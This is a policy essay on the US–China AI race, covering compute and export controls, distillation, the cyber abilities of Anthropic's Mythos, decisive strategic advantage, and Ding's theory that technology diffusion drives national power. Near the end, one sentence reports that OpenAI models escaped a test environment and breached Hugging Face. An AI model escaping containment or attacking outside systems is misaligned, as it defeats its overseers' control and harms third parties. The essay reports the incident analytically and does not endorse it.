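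Over ten years or more, the case against the controls is stronger. The money and experience that Chinese chipmakers gain now could make them competitive in the 2030s, when a few extra months of American lead in 2027 may not matter much. That risk is smaller if the limits on chipmaking machines hold, since Chinese companies can't turn extra orders into advanced chips without better machines. For the controls to last, the limits on machines probably matter more than the limits on any particular Nvidia chip.

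### Where researchers work

China trains a large share of the people who build AI in both countries. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay to work. Anthropic describes the talent in Chinese labs as world-class.

The writer Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories attract Chinese researchers with higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A researcher who moves to California is a gain for an American laboratory and a loss for a Chinese one, and may bring knowledge of unpublished methods. Researchers who return to China take similar knowledge with them.

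Where researchers choose to work depends partly on where the compute is. If Chinese researchers found that they could run far fewer experiments at home than abroad, more of them would want to leave. But a frontier laboratory needs only a few hundred very good people, and China has plenty, so a shortage of researchers is unlikely to hold China back soon.

### AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic expects a longer lead mainly because the benefits of compute compound through better algorithms and AI-assisted research. It writes that this feedback loop will speed up as models take over more of the work.

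AI could speed up AI research without lengthening America's lead. If AI speeds up research for any laboratory that has a good enough model, and Chinese laboratories get each model seven months late, they would also get each speed-up seven months late, and the lead would stay at seven months. But the same lead would mean a larger advantage in effective compute. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a laboratory seven months ahead has nearly five times as much as its rival. If growth rose to 225-fold a year, it would have nearly 24 times as much.

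The lead, measured in months, will grow only if the leader has a speed-up that the follower can't reproduce even with an equally good model. Compute could provide one, because a laboratory with sixteen times as many chips can run sixteen times as many AI researchers and more experiments. A company could also gain one by using its best model internally for months before releasing it. But American companies sell access to the models that assist their research. In Anthropic's account of how China might reach near parity, Chinese laboratories use American models for research and development.

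Anthropic says that after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The result is impressive, but the figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it concerns work where a programmer can quickly check whether a fix succeeded. AI research involves a lot of coding, but researchers also have to decide what to try and then wait for trial models to train. If coding takes half their time and AI makes it 20 times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.9 times as fast.

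Whether the loop could sustain itself without more chips depends on how much further progress each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms produces. If a doubling speeds up research enough to produce another 0.7 doublings, those lead to 0.49 more, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 doublings, so progress stops after about a tenfold gain. If each doubling led to more than one further doubling, progress would keep accelerating until it hit some other limit.

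Public data show no sign of a self-sustaining loop yet. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, even though companies were adding chips rapidly and models were getting much better at coding. The index's scale is arbitrary, so it could hide some acceleration, and it covers only released models. But such a loop ought to become visible fairly soon.

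The seven-month average also casts some doubt on the compounding argument. American laboratories have had far more compute since 2023, but their lead has not clearly grown. Anthropic says distillation and leaked chips offset the compounding. That may be right, but we would see the same record if compounding were weak, and we can't tell which explanation is right until the leaks stop.

### Would slowing down cost the lead?

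Financial Express' *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that American and Chinese leaders refused to slow AI development before their September 2026 summit, despite growing calls from researchers. A pause can't shrink America's lead by much more time than the pause lasts, which limits the force of the usual American objection that China would use it to catch up. If American laboratories stopped all progress for two weeks, their lead of more than six months would shrink by about two weeks.

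How much of its lead America would lose in a longer pause depends on why Chinese laboratories are so close behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that compute alone would put them 13 months behind and that distillation halves the gap. If so, they could catch up if American laboratories paused for about six and a half months. They would then have no stronger model to learn from, and would need another six and a half months to move ahead with their own compute. If distillation matters less than the estimate suggests, they could overtake American laboratories without that second delay.

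American companies would also recover part of the lost time if chips kept arriving during the pause. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, algorithms account for about 40% of progress. After six months without research, American laboratories would have as many chips as they would have had without the pause, but their algorithms would be behind, which would set them back about two and a half months in the long run. They could shorten that delay by adopting whatever Chinese laboratories had published in the meantime. But the companies pay for chips partly by promising investors better models, and six months without a better model could make the chips harder to afford.

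80,000 Hours argues that the race with China is a poor reason for refusing to slow down, because some of the people who stress it most have also pushed to sell China more chips. This is partly right, since stopping chip smuggling alone might lengthen the lead by two months, four times as much as a two-week pause would shorten it. But the gain would take a while to appear, and a government that paused first would be relying on enforcement that has often failed.

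### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the first scenario, the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese laboratories are close behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies that lead to the first scenario, so its premises need checking.

Anthropic cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened access to American chips. Without distillation, that ratio gives a lead of about 11 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 14 months if it grows 7.5-fold. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, provided the measures work almost perfectly, but the upper end would require a much larger compute advantage.

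| Annual growth in effective compute | Compute ratio for a 12-month lead | Compute ratio for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5× | 7.5 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 15× | 15 to 1 | 225 to 1 |
| 100× | 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

Ratios above 50 to 1 are conceivable only if China has to rely almost entirely on its own chips. Anthropic also expects AI progress to accelerate, which makes a 24-month lead harder to reach, as the table shows. Its argument depends on compounding strongly favouring the leader, which is the premise with the least evidence.

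Its date is ambitious too. If China's stock of chips tripled every year, the chips it had at the end of 2026 would still make up about a ninth of its stock two years later. Meeting the date would also require consistently stopping smuggling in the meantime. Tighter controls would probably start to affect Chinese laboratories in 2027, but the full effect would take longer.

Anthropic is inconsistent about how bad the second scenario would be. In its summary it describes Chinese companies catching up and "even overtaking America", but in the full text it puts them "only a few months behind", which is close to where they are now. The lead has held at about seven months despite smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and would probably stay there if these continued. It would shrink much only if Chinese laboratories gained compute faster than American ones, perhaps through large licensed chip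 sales.

Since May, policy has moved towards the first scenario. The administration has restricted rented compute and publicly accused the distillers, and H200 shipments have stopped. But these measures are partial, and they seem most likely to produce a lead somewhat longer than today's but under a year, an outcome the essay leaves out.

### Wang's change of mind, and the forecasts of convergence

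Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run. He describes China as an engineering state that can build quickly, and the United States as a lawyerly society that protects inventors and their wealth. Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, ten times as much as the United States. He thought that if China solved its chip shortage, it would have almost every other advantage.

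In his essay of 12 November 2026, he says he has changed his view. His first reason is that the compute gap keeps widening. American laboratories get the newest chips, while Chinese laboratories have to rent or smuggle theirs and face pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips. He expects Chinese chips to take at least a decade to come close to the best American ones. He also thinks a weak economy holds Chinese laboratories back, as does fear of the state, which humbled Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020.

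Epoch AI's data support him on chips, since the American share of new AI compute was still rising in the first half of 2026. His other reasons are weaker. Jack Ma's fall did not stop DeepSeek and Moonshot from staying within months of the frontier, and the stock-market indices he compares cover much more than AI. He still thinks China's prospects depend on getting enough compute, but he has become more pessimistic about when that will happen.

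Forecasts of convergence rely more on new models than on chips. Chow (July 2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after releases by Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article. Some experts had put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, so the long-run trend looked like steady convergence.

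But most of that narrowing came early. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had dropped to ninth by September, as American companies released new models. A Chinese model can be only weeks behind on the day it comes out even if the gap averages six or seven months. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile", which is fair, since America could lose a month or two of it through a single export decision.

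### When the lead would grow, hold or close

The lead will grow if American laboratories add chips faster than Chinese ones for several years. If American compute grew fivefold a year and controls held Chinese growth to 2.5-fold, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would double every year, and each doubling would add about three months to the lead. The lead would also grow if Chinese laboratories distilled less from American models, or if AI research became self-sustaining and the best models stayed inside American companies long enough to affect the lead.

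The American lead holds if Chinese laboratories keep getting chips and model outputs at roughly the present rate. They have done so since 2023, and smugglers and cloud companies have already adapted to several rounds of export controls.

Closing the gap is harder for China than the headlines of July suggested. Cutting America's compute advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold in three years would halve its lead, but if American laboratories increased their compute fivefold a year, Chinese ones would have to increase theirs nearly eightfold. Chinese factories can't supply that many chips this decade, so China would need licensed American sales or a collapse in the enforcement of export controls. A crash in American investment, an American pause of more than six months, or a big improvement in algorithms that Chinese laboratories kept secret could also halve the lead.

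The American lead seems most likely to be six months to a year through 2027. The February 2027 deadline for data centres will be an early test of the new rule. If the Commerce Department approves most of the licences, Chinese laboratories will keep their largest source of American compute.

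## The case that the most capable models decide the balance of power

On the frontier view, a lead of a few months in AI can shape the balance of power for years. The argument rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capabilities appear first in the most capable model.
2. The country that has them first can use them before others can respond.
3. Using them brings gains that the follower can't undo later.
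4. A lead of months can therefore matter for years.

Anthropic's main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Mythos is also the best-documented case of one country having a dangerous AI capability before the other.

### What Mythos could do that other models could not

Anthropic reported that Mythos could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. The company was describing its own product, but British government testers at UK AISI also found a large jump in ability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks. It took over the corporate network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it completed an attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model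 had done.

It is less clear whether Mythos was much better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says this claim is "just not true" and that the press repeated it uncritically. Some later results support him. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* says researchers found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs with extra prompting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, more per run than any American model in the test, at $0.81 per finding against $31.85 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test included no Anthropic models and left out some costs, so it is weak evidence about Mythos,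 but it does show that finding ordinary flaws doesn't require the best model.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder, and the best models had abilities at this stage that the followers lacked. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos, never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack, while the best American models did so for about half the flaws. Repeated attempts can't make up for a success rate of zero, but they can make up for unreliability. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten runs, so nine attempts would give it about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once, roughly what the best American models get from a single attempt. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

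### Who had Mythos, and for how long

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, mostly organizations that build or maintain important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more. Anthropic's head start was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month as Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks.

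Andrew Strait of UK AISI said in June that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive between September and November. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise expected China to have such a model "within months".

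Chinese companies claimed to have caught up much sooner. In June, 360 Security Technology released a tool that it said could find bugs about as well as Mythos. Its chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, who had a commercial interest in the claim, said such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands". Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February.

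By autumn it had become harder to tell how far behind China was, because Chinese companies had started weakening their models before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. In October China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. A public Chinese model's poor score may therefore be weak evidence of what its developer, or the Chinese state, can use privately.

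Anthropic argues that the state with jurisdiction over the leading laboratory gets first use of its models. American policy in 2026 only partly supports this. The Trump administration asked Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mint. But the government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said it would ban the company's technology from Pentagon contracts, which would keep its own armed forces from using models under its jurisdiction. JPMorganChase notes that the matter was the subject of legal proceedings in May.

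It is also unclear what geopolitical advantage the United States got from Mythos. Its known benefits so far are defensive. There is no public evidence that it helped Washington win a concession from Beijing, though a successful spying operation would probably stay secret.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In their first month with Mythos, the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

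Anthropic also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

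Schneier finds it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers, that maintainers normally get 90 days to make repairs, and that its count probably misses some repairs. It also admits that too few people are available to do the work. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

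Companies repairing their own code did much better, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That figure may include minor flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75. Even so, having staff ready to make repairs seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

The American lead in cyber capability is useful because it gives defenders what UK AISI calls "preparation time". A lead of 6.5 months leaves room for two 90-day repair periods before an equally capable Chinese model arrives, while a lead of two months is too short for even one. For software security, the lead should be long enough to find, repair and update most of the seriously flawed software. A few months could make a big difference up to that point and much less beyond it. This is a better target than "the larger, the better", which Qian found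 to be Washington's implicit answer to how large a lead it needs.

The required time may be long, because many users are slow to install patches, and having the best model doesn't protect those still running outdated software. JPMorganChase points out that scores of organizations of varying ability manage America's power grids, financial systems and hospitals, with little central support.

### Gains that expire and gains that last

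A secret vulnerability loses its value to an attacker once everyone has patched it, but what the attacker gains by using it can last longer. The attacker still has any weapon designs it stole, and a spy who has installed a hidden way back into a network may keep access after the owner fixes the original flaw. Anthropic's worry about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos is therefore reasonable, even though each flaw is useful only briefly.

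Anthropic also expects advanced models to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI produces a widening lead in other military technologies. Suppose a model doubles the speed of chip design, and China gets an equally good one 6.5 months after the United States. In those 6.5 months, American engineers do work that would once have taken 13 months, while Chinese engineers do 6.5 months' worth. The Americans have gained 6.5 months' worth of work, but with their own model, Chinese engineers can do the same amount in just over three months.

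If the model made engineers ten times faster, the Americans would gain almost five years' worth of work at the old pace, which the Chinese could do in under six months once they had a similar model. However large the speed-up, the extra head start in chip design can't be longer than the lead in AI. But if research is moving very fast, six months may separate two different generations of technology, so Anthropic is right that the gap in quality could widen even if the gap in time does not.

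Chips and weapons also have to be manufactured after they are designed. AI may shorten the design stage without making factories, test ranges or training courses ten times faster. JPMorganChase says China's control of supply chains for critical minerals and drones increasingly offsets America's greater combat experience. The United States could design a better drone first and still be slower to field it in large numbers.

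A temporary advantage has lasting effects if a country uses it to do something the follower can't reverse, such as winning a war. A six-month lead in chip design probably won't matter for long if the two countries stay at peace and both keep improving their designs.

### How quickly armed forces use new models

Anthropic says a state could field a new capability in targeting, vulnerability discovery or drone-swarm coordination in "weeks, not years". But the US military reportedly used a 20-month-old model to plan operations in Iran, which suggests that fielding new capabilities takes longer.

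Less is public about how quickly the People's Liberation Army (PLA) adopts new models. Anthropic says the PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. These purchases show interest, but not how long the models take to reach ordinary units or how well they work there. JPMorganChase finds that both militaries struggle to use AI on a large scale. It sees no decisive shift in the military balance so far, only gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision support that add up.

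"Weeks" is plausible for a small cyber unit, which can run a new model on computers it already has. A targeting system would probably take longer, because it has to work with sensors and weapons, pass safety tests and be trusted by its users. Cyber units also may not need the newest model. Ding and Anderson cite CrowdStrike researchers, who said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

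A country's lead in the AI models its military uses equals its laboratories' lead, plus its rival's delay in fielding a model, minus its own delay. If American laboratories are 6.5 months ahead but the US military takes 20 months to field a model, the PLA will have the better model in service if it takes less than 13.5 months. Cutting the American delay to ten months would gain the US military ten months, compared with 6.5 months from doubling the laboratory lead.

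### Why the pace of progress matters

The same lead in months can mean a small or an enormous difference in capability, depending on how fast models are improving. UK AISI measures progress in cyber by the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, counted in the time a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 UK AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

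If task length doubles every *d* months, a lead of 6.5 months means the leader's model can do tasks 2^(6.5/*d*) times as long as the follower's can. The table applies this formula to a follower whose model can do one day's work.

| Task length doubles every | Leader's advantage | Leader's model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.8-fold | Just under two days' work |
| 4.7 months | 2.6-fold | About two and a half days' work |
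| 4 months | 3-fold | Three days' work |
| 2 months | 9.5-fold | About two working weeks |
| 1 month | 90-fold | About four months' work |

If the leader's models can handle jobs three times as long as the follower's can, the follower can often keep up, because a person can divide a three-day job into three one-day jobs and check the results in between. Dividing a four-month project into ninety one-day jobs is much harder, because somebody has to plan the whole project and notice when an early mistake has spoiled later work. With an advantage that large, the leader could probably do things the follower could not match by adding staff.

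The frontier view therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Task length would grow about 4,000-fold in a year if it doubled every month, compared with eightfold if it doubled every four months. No recorded rate comes close to monthly doubling, which would probably require AI to take over most AI research. Anyone who expects that soon has good reason to worry about a six-month lead. There is much less reason to worry if one expects recent trends to continue, except in fields such as cyber, where a threefold difference may decide whether an attack works.

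Faster progress also puts slow institutions further behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a military using a 20-month-old model is behind its own country's best laboratory by a factor of 32. If it doubles every month, the factor is about a million. Anyone who thinks fast progress makes the laboratory lead vital should therefore worry at least as much about how long the military takes to adopt new models.

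### Could a lead be decisive?

Some writers go further and argue that the leader could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough for its holder to dominate the world. In the usual scenario, there is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems so quickly that one country pulls far ahead before its rivals can react.

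Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such dominance, since a country that can retaliate with them is very hard to coerce. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might remove this obstacle, either by finding and destroying a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible.

Either would have to work almost perfectly. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each. It would also have to trust those figures without having tried the attack in a real war. A rival could add decoys or launchers in the meantime.

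The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and say that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be too confident in Fearon's conclusion. But the same uncertainty means we can't be confident that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Its owner might be unable to control it, in which case being first would be a disaster for the owner too.

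Current models are a long way from being able to disarm a nuclear power. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends on superintelligence arriving quickly, while one country is still ahead. Even a false belief in such an advantage can be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

### Theft and sabotage

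A follower might steal a leader's advantage before it matters. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Stealing a model's parameters would be more serious than training another model on its answers, because the thief would immediately have the same model. But the leader would still have more compute, so it could run many more copies.

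Cyber skills may be harder to copy through distillation than general ones. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about hacking, so a laboratory training on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. This is a hypothesis, and Chinese companies may instead have put less work into exploits. If the hypothesis is right, American companies can keep a longer lead in the most dangerous capabilities by not selling them, though they would lose some revenue.

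A rival that believes it is about to lose for good may also try to stop the leader by hacking its laboratories or attacking its data centres. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an AI race would make a war over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely.

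The danger of Chinese sabotage is greatest if the most capable models are expected to give the United States a decisive advantage. Beijing has little reason to risk a war over American models that are slightly better at programming, but it might have one if it believed that American models would soon let Washington disarm China. Anyone proposing an American strategy based on a decisive lead therefore has to explain why China would wait while the United States got it. Chinese leaders might not recognize the danger in time, but American leaders might be equally slow to recognize and use their advantage.

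David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND have proposed a "rideout" strategy that doesn't depend on America reaching AGI first, according to JPMorganChase. It would reduce the risk that a rival attacks to disrupt American progress towards AGI, and limit the harm if the rival gained an AI-based military advantage first. This seems sensible, since better cyber defences and weapons that can survive a surprise attack would be useful whoever leads.

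### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a better model quickly makes anyone more powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use the products. The later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to test a product and change the way they work. If they are right, a follower will usually match a model before the leader has made much use of it.

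The 20-month-old model in Iran fits this argument well. So does the shortage of people that delayed the open-source repairs even though Mythos had made finding flaws much faster. AI might eventually do the testing and repairs as well, but somebody would still have to decide to trust it with a weapon or a power grid.

Cyberattacks are the main case in which slow adoption can make a short lead in AI more valuable. To secure a widely used program, its maintainers have to write a fix and thousands of users have to install it, while an attacker needs to find only one valuable user who hasn't. A small government team could start using a new model within days, and slow institutions on the other side would give it more time to do damage.

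Defenders can still limit that damage without the best model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and breached Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that used open-weight models to help fend them off. A state some months behind in AI can do the same, provided it is already using the models it has in its defences.

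## The case that wide use matters more than invention

If armies and companies take years to put a new model to work, the country that adopts AI fastest may gain more than the country that invents it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a detailed historical argument for this in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that economic leadership went to the country that spread a new technology through its whole economy, even when rivals were ahead in science or in the most glamorous industries. Ding doesn't think this favours China, because he thinks the United States is much better at spreading technology.

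### Two accounts of how technology makes a country powerful

Ding argues against the *leading-sector* account, in which each technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, such as textiles or chemicals, and the country that monopolizes innovation in them becomes the leading power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have historically become hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will spend heavily on research, train elite scientists and try to keep their discoveries from rivals.

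Drezner has since accepted part of Ding's criticism, agreeing that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors and too little to general-purpose technologies. He does so in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply by Ding.

General-purpose technologies have uses in most industries, but Ding argues in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (2022) that they bring benefits only when those industries make changes of their own. The field is therefore too broad for one country to monopolize, and most of the gains arise outside the industry that makes the technology. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

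Electric cars illustrate the difference. Ding points out in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024) that advances in AI are changing the electric-car industry, but not the reverse. He therefore doubts that China's success with electric cars will do much for its long-term growth.

### Why the gains take decades

The gains from electricity came late because factories had to change first. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding explains that factory owners first replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor. It still drove every machine through the same shafts and belts, so efficiency barely improved. Productivity rose only after owners powered each machine separately and rearranged the whole factory. Ding expects AI to need similar reorganization and to take several decades to noticeably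 affect the economy.

Somebody in each firm has to know how to make such changes. Ding's theory therefore centres on what he calls *skill infrastructure*, the schools, universities and training schemes that produce large numbers of people able to apply a technology. He writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most." Engineering courses turn what the first users learned into standard methods, so later users don't have to work everything out again. Governments have a role because firms may train too few people, for fear of losing them to competitors.

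The makers of a technology also need links with its users. A company that develops a general AI model doesn't have every industry's data, and Ding argues that it can't build every application alone. It has to share information with other firms and universities. Common standards also help, because users can invest in the technology without worrying that it will soon change direction. Secrecy does more harm here than in an industry such as aircraft, where leaked designs mostly help competitors. Ding also expects civilian demand to matter more than military demand, because the technology has many more civilian uses.

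In Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding argues that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on having good channels between Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

### Three industrial revolutions

| Industrial revolution | Country that led the economy | What it spread widely | Where a rival was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
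| First | Britain | Mechanization | France made many major breakthroughs |
| Second (1870–1914) | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Germany led in chemistry |
| Third (late 20th century) | United States | Computers | Japan led in consumer electronics |

According to Ding, Britain had no clear advantage in great inventors during the First Industrial Revolution, but it did have a large number of people who understood applied mechanics. Many of them learned it at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and they could install and adapt machines in many trades. This case is the weakest test of Ding's theory, because the leading-sector account also predicts British success and differs only about the reason, which it says was textiles and steam. Ding told a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that he is asking how technology contributed to Britain's rise, if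 it did drive that rise, and isn't offering a complete explanation.

The American case is a better test, because the leading-sector account predicts that Germany would come out ahead. German chemists were so far ahead that the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. But American firms adopted machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely, in almost every branch of industry. Precise cutting allowed them to make interchangeable parts, so workers no longer had to fit each piece by hand. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, considers this wide adoption a key reason the American economy sustained faster growth than Britain's or Germany's. The United States had trained a wider base of mechanical engineers than its rivals.

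Japan matters most for the comparison with China because many Americans once feared it for similar reasons. By Ding's account, Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and in parts of the car and semiconductor industries. But Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

Ding's strongest evidence comes from the details of Japan's slowdown. He compares Japanese and American growth in *total factor productivity*, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Japan kept pace in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in those that used a lot of it. Ding blames this partly on a shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally, whereas American universities adapted their own courses.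 Japan's strict immigration rules also kept foreign engineers out.

### The Soviet Union's diffusion deficit

Ding says that a country has a *diffusion deficit* when it is good at producing new technology but much worse at getting people to use it. A *diffusion surplus* is the reverse. The United States had a surplus in the late 19th century, when it borrowed much of its science from Europe and used it very widely.

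The Soviet Union is Ding's main example of a diffusion deficit. It launched the first satellite in 1957, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But a study of nine technologies, described in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. The CIA concluded in 1969 that every major branch of Soviet industry used worse technology, on average, than its counterparts in the United States and Western Europe.

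Central planning was a large part of the problem. Soviet planners could order factories to meet production targets, but small and medium-sized firms had little reason to adopt new methods on their own. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing, and it became clear that Western observers had overestimated the country's technological strength by judging it on research and inventions.

### How Ding measured China's deficit

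The Global Innovation Index ranks countries on many indicators each year. Ding sorted the 2020 indicators into an innovation group and a diffusion group. The innovation indicators included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion indicators included how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

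| | Average rank for innovation | Average rank for diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 places |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 places |

The United States and China were almost level on innovation, but China ranked 20 places lower on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, but its gap was less than half the size of China's. The result depends on how Ding grouped the indicators, and average rankings don't show how large the differences between countries are.

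His other evidence supports the same conclusion. A 2017 index ranked China 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers co-written by university and company researchers as China did.

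Ding also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He treats this as a low bar for being able to train ordinary AI engineers, but it seems an odd measure for his purpose, because a college can teach people to use AI without producing research at that level.

All these figures predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't measure how widely Chinese firms use AI today. They are better evidence of how well Chinese institutions spread earlier digital technologies. In his 2024 essay, Ding adds newer obstacles, such as political censorship, a reported shortage of 5 million AI workers, and universities without enough computing power to give students practical experience. He also warns that top-down methods, which worked for high-speed rail, suit general-purpose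 technologies badly, a warning that the state programme AI Plus directly tests.

But some Chinese policy fits Ding's recommendations quite well. In a 2022 paper, Ding found that Beijing was encouraging open-source AI software, despite its reputation for focusing mainly on self-sufficiency and a few national champions. Since then, Chinese laboratories have released many of their best models with open weights. If open information helps a general-purpose technology spread, these releases should help Chinese firms adopt AI, although foreign firms can download the same models.

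### When a weaker model produces more

A country with a weaker AI model can gain more from AI if more of its firms use it. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 firms, and each firm produces $1 million worth of goods a year. The leader's model raises the output of any firm that uses it by 10%, and the follower's by 8%. If 200 firms use AI in the leader's country and 400 in the follower's, AI adds $20 million a year to the leader's output and $32 million to the follower's.

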